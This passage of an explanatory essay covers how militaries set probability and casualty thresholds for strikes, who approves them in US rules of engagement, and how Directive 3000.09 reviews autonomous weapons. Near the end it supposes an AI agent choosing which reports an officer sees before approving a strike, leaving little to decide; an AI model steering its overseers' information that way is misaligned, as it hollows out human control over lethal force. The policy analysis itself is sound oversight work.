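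The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, goes further. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that nobody can reduce a person's legal status to numerical values in a weapon's target profile. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he plans to sell them for himself, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy. A camera would record the same actions in both cases. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also considers it difficult or impossible to use autonomous weapons lawfully against objects that are civilian unless someone puts them to military use, such as a white van.

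This argument is strongest against a machine that must work from sensors alone. An analyst with an intercepted phone call could in principle put a probability on the thief's intentions. But p has to be the probability of something defined, so a lawyer must first say what counts as a threat. Better cameras won't show whether the van counts as one if it belongs to a fighter's brother who sometimes delivers food.

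Lawyers also disagree about how much of this work anyone can finish before launch. The ICRC says that when commanders activate an autonomous weapon, they must assess every strike it could make in the whole area and period in which it will operate. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully perform it until the weapon has found a target. On this view, leaders can set the threshold in advance, but someone or something must still establish that a particular person or object meets it.

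### Can a number express proportionality?

The formula can also include harm to bystanders, since even a van that is certainly a threat may be parked beside a clinic. If C is the expected loss to bystanders, a strike is worthwhile only when p exceeds (W + C)/(W + M). With W nine times M and C half of M, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If C is at least as large as M, a strike is not worthwhile even when the van is certainly a threat.

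The law instead forbids "excessive" civilian harm, which doesn't just mean harm greater than the military advantage. Harm and advantage also have no common unit. A commander can estimate how many people are in the clinic, but can't measure how many of their lives destroying a van is worth.

Some researchers have tried to model the comparison anyway. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model that weighs expected incidental harm against military advantage. In *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis (2026) trained algorithms to classify attacks and argues that they can automate the assessment in a transparent and interpretable way. The algorithms were highly accurate, but Maathuis measured their accuracy against a fixed set of rules. The result shows that software can learn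 such rules, but not whether a reasonable commander would agree with them.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI systems, and that doing so may be technically impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

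*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that AI fits easily into legal thinking about proportionality because that thinking already resembled cost-benefit analysis. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner expects AI to make the law of targeting more mechanical and objective.

### Should leaders write the weights down?

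The best argument for explicit weights is that every decision to fire already implies them. A soldier who strikes knowing there is a 77% chance that the target is a threat treats a wrongful strike as at most about 3.3 times as bad as a missed threat. Another soldier may require 95%, and the people in the van cannot know which one they will meet. If leaders write down a ratio of nine to one, soldiers can apply it consistently, and lawyers and legislators can argue for twenty to one instead.

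Critics reply that the number will look more objective than it is. During the Vietnam War, the American military scored hamlets numerically to track its progress in the countryside, but subjective and manipulated entries made the scores unreliable. A commander who wants to strike the van could similarly raise the estimate of M until the formula allows it. Schmitt and Schauss, who wrote a formula themselves, say nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. They offer theirs as a way to think about uncertainty and warn against applying it mechanically.

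Most of these objections are much weaker against a number that can only forbid a strike than against one that authorises it. An army could prohibit strikes on vans below 0.9 and still require an officer to consider the clinic, the reliability of the sources and the legal status of the driver for every van above it. This would keep the consistency that Santoro wants without using the number to settle proportionality. But officers might start to treat 0.91 as permission. Their superiors could watch for this by recording how often officers refuse a strike that passes the threshold, and why.

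## How do existing rules decide who may approve a strike?

Armed forces already use thresholds to decide who must approve a strike. In the American system, the approver depends on the target, the weapon and how many civilians the attack is likely to hurt. A higher estimate of civilian harm can move the decision from a general in the field to the president. Officials designed this system for human crews, but an army that sets limits for a machine would be extending it.

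### How does each level adapt the rules?

American operations abroad start from the Standing Rules of Engagement. The 2005 edition, which the Department of Defense (2023) has released with its secret parts blacked out, was still the latest in late 2025, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. The rules are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs senior approval or someone has restricted it.

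Leaders adapt these rules through supplemental measures, a numbered list of options. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the defence secretary's approval. This is withheld authority, a power that a senior level does not delegate. Measures 100 to 599 let commanders restrict what their own forces do.

In an example from the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a combatant commander's rules allow unobserved indirect fire, such as shelling a target that nobody on the American side can see. A subordinate task force commander can still forbid it for every unit in the task force. A captain who thinks the ban is a mistake can request a change, but any headquarters the request passes through can refuse it. Commanders who tighten rules that the defence secretary has approved must notify the secretary.

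Mark Martins, a retired army lawyer cited by Just Security, wrote that as many as nine levels of command may add to the standing rules. A soldier may receive the resulting rules on a pocket-sized card. Some of the prohibitions may have nothing to do with the law of war. A government may forbid a lawful attack to keep an ally or avoid a wider war, and the soldier usually won't learn why.

Leaders can also declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Troops must wait for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent before attacking anyone else.

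### Why do the rules treat self-defence separately?

Troops under fire may have no time to ask permission, and their radio may not work. Unit commanders therefore always keep the right and duty to defend their units, and no supplemental measure can remove either. They may respond to an attack or a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and forces at any level may judge whether a threat qualifies.

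This exception is broad, and calling a strike defensive can change who approves it. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes how this worked in Africa under President Biden. Planned strikes went through the Joint Staff and the executive branch, but the regional command could usually authorise a defensive strike when American or designated partner forces were in imminent danger. A commander who sent troops on patrol with a partner force might soon have grounds for a strike that Washington would have refused as a planned attack. As one safeguard, only the president or the defence secretary can extend self-defence to foreign forces.

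### What must an approver find out?

For a planned strike, an officer with target engagement authority decides, under the rules in force, whether to attack a particular target. Senior commanders delegate this power. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* explains that an air commander, for example, receives operational authority from the commander of the whole joint force.

The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for Pentagon lawyers, lists five questions to answer before an attack. Attackers must ask whether they can positively identify the target, whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects, and whether another weapon or method would spare them. If no alternative would, they must estimate how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. They must then decide whether that harm is excessive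 and whether the rules require someone more senior to approve the attack.

Positive identification means "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military target. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two officers could apply it to the same van and reach different conclusions.

The questions about civilians lead to a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out five levels of analysis, and analysts stop at the first level that gives a "low" result. At level 1, they mark the area around the target where the weapon could be dangerous and look for civilians or protected buildings inside it. If they find any, they move to the next level and try to shrink the area, for example by choosing a precise aimpoint, a smaller bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground.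 A low result at a higher level therefore comes with conditions the crew must follow.

At the first three levels, "low" means that someone standing in the open outside the danger area could still be seriously or fatally wounded, but the chance is less than 10%.

If nothing makes the danger area small enough, analysts estimate casualties at level 5. They multiply the affected area by its expected population density and by a casualty factor. The briefing's diagram uses factors of 1 and 0.25. Population figures differ between day and night because people leave offices for home in the evening.

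Until 2018, analysts then compared the result with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit that the president, the defence secretary or a combatant commander set for each operation. In a revised version of the methodology, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) classed any target above the cut-off as "sensitive". According to the 2009 briefing, sensitive targets need approval from the president or the defence secretary.

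### Following one strike up the chain

Suppose analysts have positively identified a small building from which a militia runs its radio network. Under the pre-2018 system, the rules for this operation let a one-star general approve a strike expected to cause no civilian casualties. A task force commander can approve one expected to cause up to 5, and the combatant commander up to 15, which is the cut-off. These numbers are invented because the real ones are in operational orders that are usually secret.

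| Where the building stands | What the estimate shows | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a field | No civilians in the danger area | The general |
| Near a farmhouse | A smaller bomb with a delayed fuse would spare the farmhouse | The general, if the crew uses that bomb and fuse |
| A short distance from a block of flats | 12 residents × 0.25 = 3 casualties | The task force commander |
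| Against the wall of the flats | 12 residents × 1 = 12 casualties | The combatant commander |
| Against the same wall, during a street market | 40 residents and shoppers × 1 = 40 casualties | The defence secretary or the president |

If the attack waited until the market closed, it would no longer need approval from Washington. A slide by Van Hoofstat (2017) shows a similar choice for a headquarters in Libya, with an attack permitted only at night. The figures on the slide, "D:250, N:12", are apparently the expected casualties by day and by night. Requiring senior approval gives commanders a reason to look for a less harmful method, but also a reason to prefer a low casualty estimate.

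Some targets require higher approval regardless of the casualty estimate. If the militia moved into a school, the building would probably be on the no-strike list of protected places, and the combatant commander or a designated representative would normally have to remove it from the list before anyone could attack. But if the militia opened fire on American troops from the school, the troops could usually fire back without waiting for the list to change. A strike whose effects might cross a border also counts as sensitive and needs higher approval.

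### What can the estimate miss?

This system sends a strike to a more senior officer when analysts expect it to hurt bystanders, but it may not do so when they have the wrong target. If they mistake a family's home in a field for a military target, the estimate shows no civilians nearby and the strike stays with the most junior approver. The Joint Chiefs warned in 2009 that most recent collateral damage incidents had come from misidentified targets. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by nobody could reasonably have predicted.

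An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows what can happen when the estimate is wrong. Defense Daily reports that the strike targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed them but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The brigadier general with target engagement authority didn't know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known. A higher approver with the same information would have had no better reason to stop it.

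A limit of five expected casualties offers little protection if strikes estimated to cause five often cause fifteen. Estimates can improve only if someone compares them with what happened. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that the military never made this comparison because it had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015. He recalled using old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon replied that measuring the effect of one estimation tool is generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who helped write a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm differed.

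### Where did the casualty cut-offs come from?

Commanders wanted the cut-offs partly to be freer of their lawyers, according to Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who ran drone operations in 2001. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. Gersten told Defense Daily that the air commander wanted to strike, but a lawyer in Florida refused because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Omar escaped. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people were present, a commander could then go ahead without an argument.

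The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until leaders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Gersten said the limit also depended on the target's importance, and gave figures of 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero for a typical low-level commander.

The Pentagon removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. The methodology that replaced the 2015 version is classified, so the public can't see the current criteria for referring a strike to a higher level. The military still estimates casualties, and the current course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a worksheet for it.

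Gersten later made such referrals himself, as a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State. He sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and by his account Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The calls may have been a formality, or Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case because he would have to wake a four-star general. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it leaves out the requests he decided not to make.

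Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs who had moved to Human Rights Watch, made a similar case for the cut-offs. She said they forced leaders to discuss, before entering a war, how much civilian harm was acceptable.

### How have American counterterrorism rules changed?

The level of approval required has risen and fallen most visibly for strikes on suspected terrorists outside conventional war zones. CBS describes a leaked study of how the Obama administration authorised drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Each strike needed approval from all seven decision-makers, including the president, the combatant commander, the CIA and the host country. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and there could be no contradictory intelligence. Planners also had to expect minimal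 civilian casualties.

Obama's May 2013 guidance set a stricter standard for strikes outside areas of active hostilities than the "reasonable certainty" of positive identification. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The guidance didn't express either standard as a number.

Donald Trump replaced this guidance in 2017. His rules let commanders approve strikes within plans that the White House had agreed for each country, without senior officials in Washington vetting each strike. They kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the normal standard but allowed exceptions. Joe Biden's 2022 rules returned more decisions to the White House, requiring the president's approval before commanders could add a suspected terrorist to the target list. They also restored the near-certainty standard. A defence official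 told CBS that Biden's policies were carbon copies of those from Obama's second term.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that again lowered the level of command at which strikes could be approved. Commanders no longer needed Washington to approve strikes case by case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025). CBS reported that the directive also widened the range of people commanders could target, but couldn't establish whether it kept the older conditions on intelligence and civilian harm. Hegseth dismissed several top military lawyers the same month.

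Ceder, a Military Times reporter, adds that the new rules apply to targets officially designated as terrorists. Trump had signed an order in January 2025 to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Ceder reports that the order and the new strike rules together let senior officers attack cartels with fewer approvals. Whoever controls the list of designated groups can therefore extend commanders' authority without changing the approval rules. But a designation doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, and Just Security argues that strikes on alleged drug boats later in 2025 had no clear legal justification.

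### Should senior leaders approve strikes themselves?

Several approvers can catch mistakes that one would miss. If seven approvers each notice 30% of mistaken strikes and judge independently, at least one of them will object to about 92% of the mistakes. But adding approvers also causes delay and lost opportunities. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of sound strikes, the group will block about 30% of them.

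Requiring seven approvers helps less if they all rely on the same file. The 2011 process partly protected against this, because a host government or a CIA officer may know things that a military staff doesn't.

Central approval also makes it harder for political leaders to distance themselves from a strike. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, then struck it again, killing survivors of the first strike. Axios' *White House defends Hegseth and second strike on boat near Venezuela* (2025) reports the White House's account that Hegseth authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley directed the engagement. Hegseth said he watched the first strike, left for a meeting and learned a couple of hours later of the decision to strike again. Michigan Public (2025) quotes him as saying that Bradley had "complete authority" to make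 that decision.

Hegseth's written order contained no instructions about survivors, according to two officials cited in The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*. They also denied that he went further in a spoken order, contradicting a Washington Post report that he had ordered the killing of everyone aboard. By their account, the order left an admiral to decide one of the operation's most serious legal questions. If the second strike had required Hegseth's own approval, it would be much harder to dispute whose decision it was.

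The main argument for delegation is speed. A defence official cited by Ceder said military leaders felt the Biden administration had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed their response to targets that might soon move. Officers closer to the fighting may also know the area better, although the general in charge of the Mosul strike was relatively close and still lacked the crucial fact. The defence official who spoke to CBS thought the 2025 change could weaken terrorist groups faster but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

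David Deptula, a retired air force general, goes further, arguing that very strict limits can cause civilian deaths. He told Defense Daily that the zero cut-off prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. His argument implies that leaders should count deaths from delay as well as deaths from strikes, but he offered no estimate of either.

Some evidence suggests that tighter rules protect civilians. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes in populated parts of Afghanistan, a few months after signing the collateral damage instruction. According to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), later military analysis found that his directive and commanders' emphasis on it contributed to a fall in civilian casualties from air power. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said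 there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. But commanders may set low cut-offs in quieter periods and raise them before a major urban battle, so a simple comparison would exaggerate their effect. McChrystal also changed what troops could do, not just who approved it, so the Afghan evidence supports tighter restrictions more than it supports requiring approval from Washington.

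### What could carry over to AI systems?

The Pentagon has generally applied the same rules to an aircraft's weapons whether or not it has a pilot on board. In a court declaration, Manes (2010) quotes a Pentagon letter saying that weapons fired by drones are "treated identically" to those fired by other aircraft. An autonomous drone could fit into the same approval chain, with a named officer holding target engagement authority for the attacks that the drone's limits permit. Whether engineers can turn those limits into reliable code is a separate problem.

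The most useful feature to keep is that each level of command can tighten the rules on its own but needs permission to loosen them. A captain could shrink a drone's search area or ban one category of target, but couldn't enlarge the area or add a category without permission. The drone's software could enforce this by accepting looser settings only from the level with authority to approve them.

Rules that permit whatever they don't forbid are less suitable for machines. They rely on commanders to use judgment in cases the rules don't cover, and a machine may not recognise such a case. The American rules for using force at home are a better model, because troops need the defence secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that those rules don't already approve. A drone could similarly be limited to attacks that its orders expressly allow.

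An AI system could also flag more kinds of doubt to a senior officer. The 2009 methodology normally required images less than 90 days old, and software could check the age of every image before each strike. Even if the casualty estimate is zero, the software could refer a case to the officer when the identification is weak or when live video has been missing for two days, as in Mosul. This would address misidentification, which casualty cut-offs largely fail to cover.

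This arrangement could fail if too many strikes needed a superior's approval. If software proposed 200 targets a day and 5% exceeded a commander's limit, a superior would receive ten requests a day. Gersten's calls to Austin could work as a deterrent because they were inconvenient. Ten routine requests a day would be easier to approve without much thought, and the superior might raise the limit to stop them. Leaders would need to restrict how many targets the system can propose, or provide enough staff to examine them.

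Self-defence is the hardest exception to extend to autonomous drones. It exists largely because troops may die while they wait for permission, but an army can accept the loss of a drone with nobody on board. A drone allowed to fire whenever it detected hostile intent would have the broadest authority in the rules, based on the most subjective judgment. The exception is easier to justify for a drone protecting a convoy, since there are people in the trucks. Leaders could allow such a drone to fire at incoming missiles but require a person's approval before it attacks whoever launched them.

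AI could also close one existing gap. The 2009 methodology didn't require estimates for tank guns, machine guns and many smaller aircraft weapons, because making one for every burst of fire was impractical. Software might produce a rough estimate in less than a second, so leaders could require one even for a small armed drone.

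## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded?

In the United States, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior defence officials before formal development begins, and a second approval before troops can use them in operations. The Pentagon calls this senior review. It exempts many weapons that can choose their own targets, and it does not cover targeting software.

The Department of Defense sets the rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, but the 2023 edition appears to be the latest public version.

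### Which weapons does the directive cover?

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, both lethal and non-lethal. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon.

A weapon is autonomous if it can select targets itself, and semi-autonomous if an operator must select each target or a "specific target group". A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact. Just Security gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. A person flew it until the final dive, but it could keep chasing the chosen target if the radio link failed.

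Just Security also finds it unclear how narrowly an operator must define a target group. That criticism is fair when a formation of tanks scatters, but the directive is clear that neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group. An operator who sends a drone against four tanks at a crossroads has therefore selected its targets. If the operator instead orders it to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the drone selects them.

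The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous based on its intended use, so a drone that could find and attack targets on its own still qualifies if nobody plans to use that ability. Without this rule, senior officials might have to review every missile with software that could do this. But the rule also means that a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs review and one that doesn't. As a safeguard, the directive bars combatant commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would have required review, unless they get specific approval.

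### What standard must the weapon meet?

Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and don't have to control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty stretch of desert for half an hour might meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

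The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It defines weapons that attack without further human input and explains how to get them approved. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the Pentagon's 2023 update, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official maintains that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

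The directive is more demanding about testing. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and show that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. The tests must also give confidence that the weapon will stay within its commanders' limits on time and area.

None of these requirements includes a numerical threshold. The directive calls for minimising failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so officials decide how many wrongly attacked vehicles are acceptable at a level below the directive.

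### Who approves the weapon, and what do they check?

Before an autonomous weapon that requires senior review is fielded, three officials must all approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An earlier approval is required before formal development, when the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman must all approve.

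At the first review, the officials mostly check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for evidence that the finished weapon works. By then, testers must have tried it in realistic conditions, operators must have adequate training and a display they can understand, and lawyers must have completed a full review. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

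The early review matters because a design is cheaper to change before the Pentagon has spent years on it. But Horowitz confirmed in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work before Milestone B, the procurement stage at which formal development of a major weapon starts. Engineers can therefore build and test an experimental hunting drone without senior approval. They do need senior approval to use it in war, even as a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding.

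The three officials are supported by a working group that includes representatives of the Pentagon's lawyers, independent testers and AI office, and of the Joint Staff. The group also advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when they ask. The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need approval, so the organisation that wants a weapon will often be the first to judge whether it is exempt. Pentagon procurement guidance must require a written record of that judgment.

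### Three systems on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart with four questions, and a "yes" to any of them lets a weapon skip senior review. The first is whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or close enough to a weapon that officials have already approved. The next two cover supervised autonomous weapons that defend people or uncrewed vehicles, and the last covers autonomous non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical impact.

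The table applies these rules to a ship's defence gun, a drone that hunts vehicles by itself, and software that only recommends targets.

| | Ship's defence gun | Hunting drone | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon system? | Yes | Yes | No, so the directive doesn't apply |
| Does an operator select the targets? | No | No | Yes, but the question doesn't arise |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, for supervised defence of a crewed ship | No | The question doesn't arise |
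| Must it meet the directive's testing rules? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, before development and before fielding | No |

The gun is exempt from senior review because a sailor supervises it and can stop it, and because it defends a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. The gun would need senior review if the navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it or planned to use it against people.

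It is reasonable to treat such guns differently because they fire at a narrow set of targets near the ship, and a sailor who had to approve each shot might be too late. But a crewed aircraft is also equipment, so the exemption can include weapons that could kill a crew by mistake. Patriot batteries, which are air defences of this broad type, were involved in fatal accidents in 2003, though senior review might not have prevented them.

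The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is looser in one respect. A gun on a crewed ship is exempt only when used for local defence against an urgent or overwhelming attack. The directive sets no such condition for a supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat, provided its targets are equipment. This is surprising, since a navy can more easily accept losing an uncrewed boat than a crewed ship.

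The drone would need approval at both stages because no exemption applies. It isn't defending anything, and its orders are to attack any tank in the valley, which is a class of targets and not a specific group. The officials would have to ask whether it stays inside the valley, what it does when a bus approaches its target, and whether the enemy can fool it with decoys. The service could avoid both approvals by having an operator select each tank, even if the drone and its software stayed the same.

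Targeting software doesn't go through the flow chart, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions several things such software does, including identifying possible targets, drawing an operator's attention to them and setting priorities. A drone that did these things would have to pass the directive's tests and have a display that trained operators could readily understand. These requirements wouldn't apply to separate software doing the same work at a headquarters, though it might influence many more strikes.

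### How often does senior review happen?

The review may be rare. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review (DefenseScoop, 2023). The armed forces may not have wanted many weapons that would need it, or the exemptions may have covered the ones they wanted. In August 2023, a senior defence expert said the review process had started under the new edition but declined to give details because they were classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the officials have approved, changed or rejected.

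Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual procurement approvals. Many counter-drone weapons are exempt if they can fire without an operator choosing each target. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Slow approval can leave a base undefended, so there is a case for recording delays. But the rule also gives officials a reason to approve a doubtful request, since a refusal will draw attention.

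Independent testers can't examine everything either. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast procurement route. Most of these programmes may not involve autonomy. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on every procurement route, but without independent oversight the service buying the weapon may be the main judge of its own tests.

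The directive also requires senior officials to verify, before approving a weapon that uses AI, that it will be consistent with a separate plan for responsible AI, which dates from 2022 and has 64 parts. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), GAO found that 29 parts were still unfinished in April 2026. The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten positions. GAO also found that the Pentagon counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put into practice. A reviewer could confirm that a drone followed the plan without learning much about whether it was reliable.

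### Who can waive the review?

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklists but doesn't mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so those should still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, the defence secretary must now notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. It can include a classified annex. The same duty will apply under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

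Since the deadline runs from the date of the waiver, troops could use the weapon for almost a month before Congress hears about it. The committees could still object to a long waiver or refuse further money. The duty to notify Congress doesn't apply when a service decides that its weapon is exempt, because an exempt weapon needs no waiver. A service that reads an exemption too generously could therefore attract less attention than one that openly asks to skip the review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must also report to Congress each year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to that report.

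### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

Trump ordered the rewrite in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

NSPM-11 also replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The earlier memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, aimed to use AI for national security while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. NSPM-11 keeps a commitment to civil liberties and calls for rigorous testing, but it puts more emphasis on speed and blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure no company can switch off a system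 that troops depend on.

Directive 3000.09 is a separate Pentagon policy, so replacing NSM-25 didn't cancel it. NSPM-11 requires the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it doesn't direct the Pentagon to remove senior review or widen the exemptions. Officials could read this requirement as support for the existing review, or they could decide that the review is one of the unnecessary barriers.

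There appears to be no public report of a new edition as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees could learn of a new edition before the public does.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that would use these weapons. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability. The memo also set a deadline of 31 December for talks with Congress about giving it procurement powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review.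 If the new command can develop its own weapons, the rewrite of the directive should give it the same duty.

### What do critics want from the rewrite?

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warns that a rushed update could weaken reviews and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians (Gallego, 2026). An ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego adds that adversaries therefore have a reason to cause an accident, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly. The 2023 directive directly guards against such manipulation by requiring tests against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon.

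Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when it results from software that recommends targets. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June but told NOTUS shortly before then that Hegseth's office hadn't replied.

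Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 edition could already accommodate new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own side but a weaker interest in avoiding civilian deaths that their enemies can't exploit, so reliability alone may not protect civilians enough. Horowitz also wanted Congress to legally require human judgment over the use of force, and the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would do some of this.

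CSIS welcomes the annual review but argues that it will matter only if the Pentagon expands its definition of an autonomous weapon to include software. A program that assigned targets to a hundred drones and ordered them to attack would then need the same review as a drone that chose its own targets. At present, a military service might submit each drone separately as a semi-autonomous weapon and leave out the program that assigns the targets.

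This proposal would not cover the targeting software in the table, because a person still approves each of its recommendations. CSIS expects such software to start acting without an operator soon, and the proposed definition would then apply. To cover software that only recommends, the Pentagon would need a different test, such as whether a wrong output could lead to an attack on the wrong target. That test could also cover maps, translation tools and weather forecasts, and three senior officials couldn't review them all. The directive's testing and display requirements could apply to any software that recommends targets, while only software that can order an attack would need senior review.

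Just Security raises a related problem with AI agents that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. An agent might choose which drone to move, which sensor to point and which reports to show an officer, who then approves the strike. No single step selects and attacks a target, but the steps together may leave the officer with little to decide. It is unclear how the directive would classify such an agent.

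### How do legal reviews and British policy compare?

A legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is narrower than senior review because it covers only whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. A drone that often misidentified friendly tanks as enemy ones might pass, since the law of war doesn't forbid accidental attacks on one's own side. Senior officials could still reject it as unreliable.

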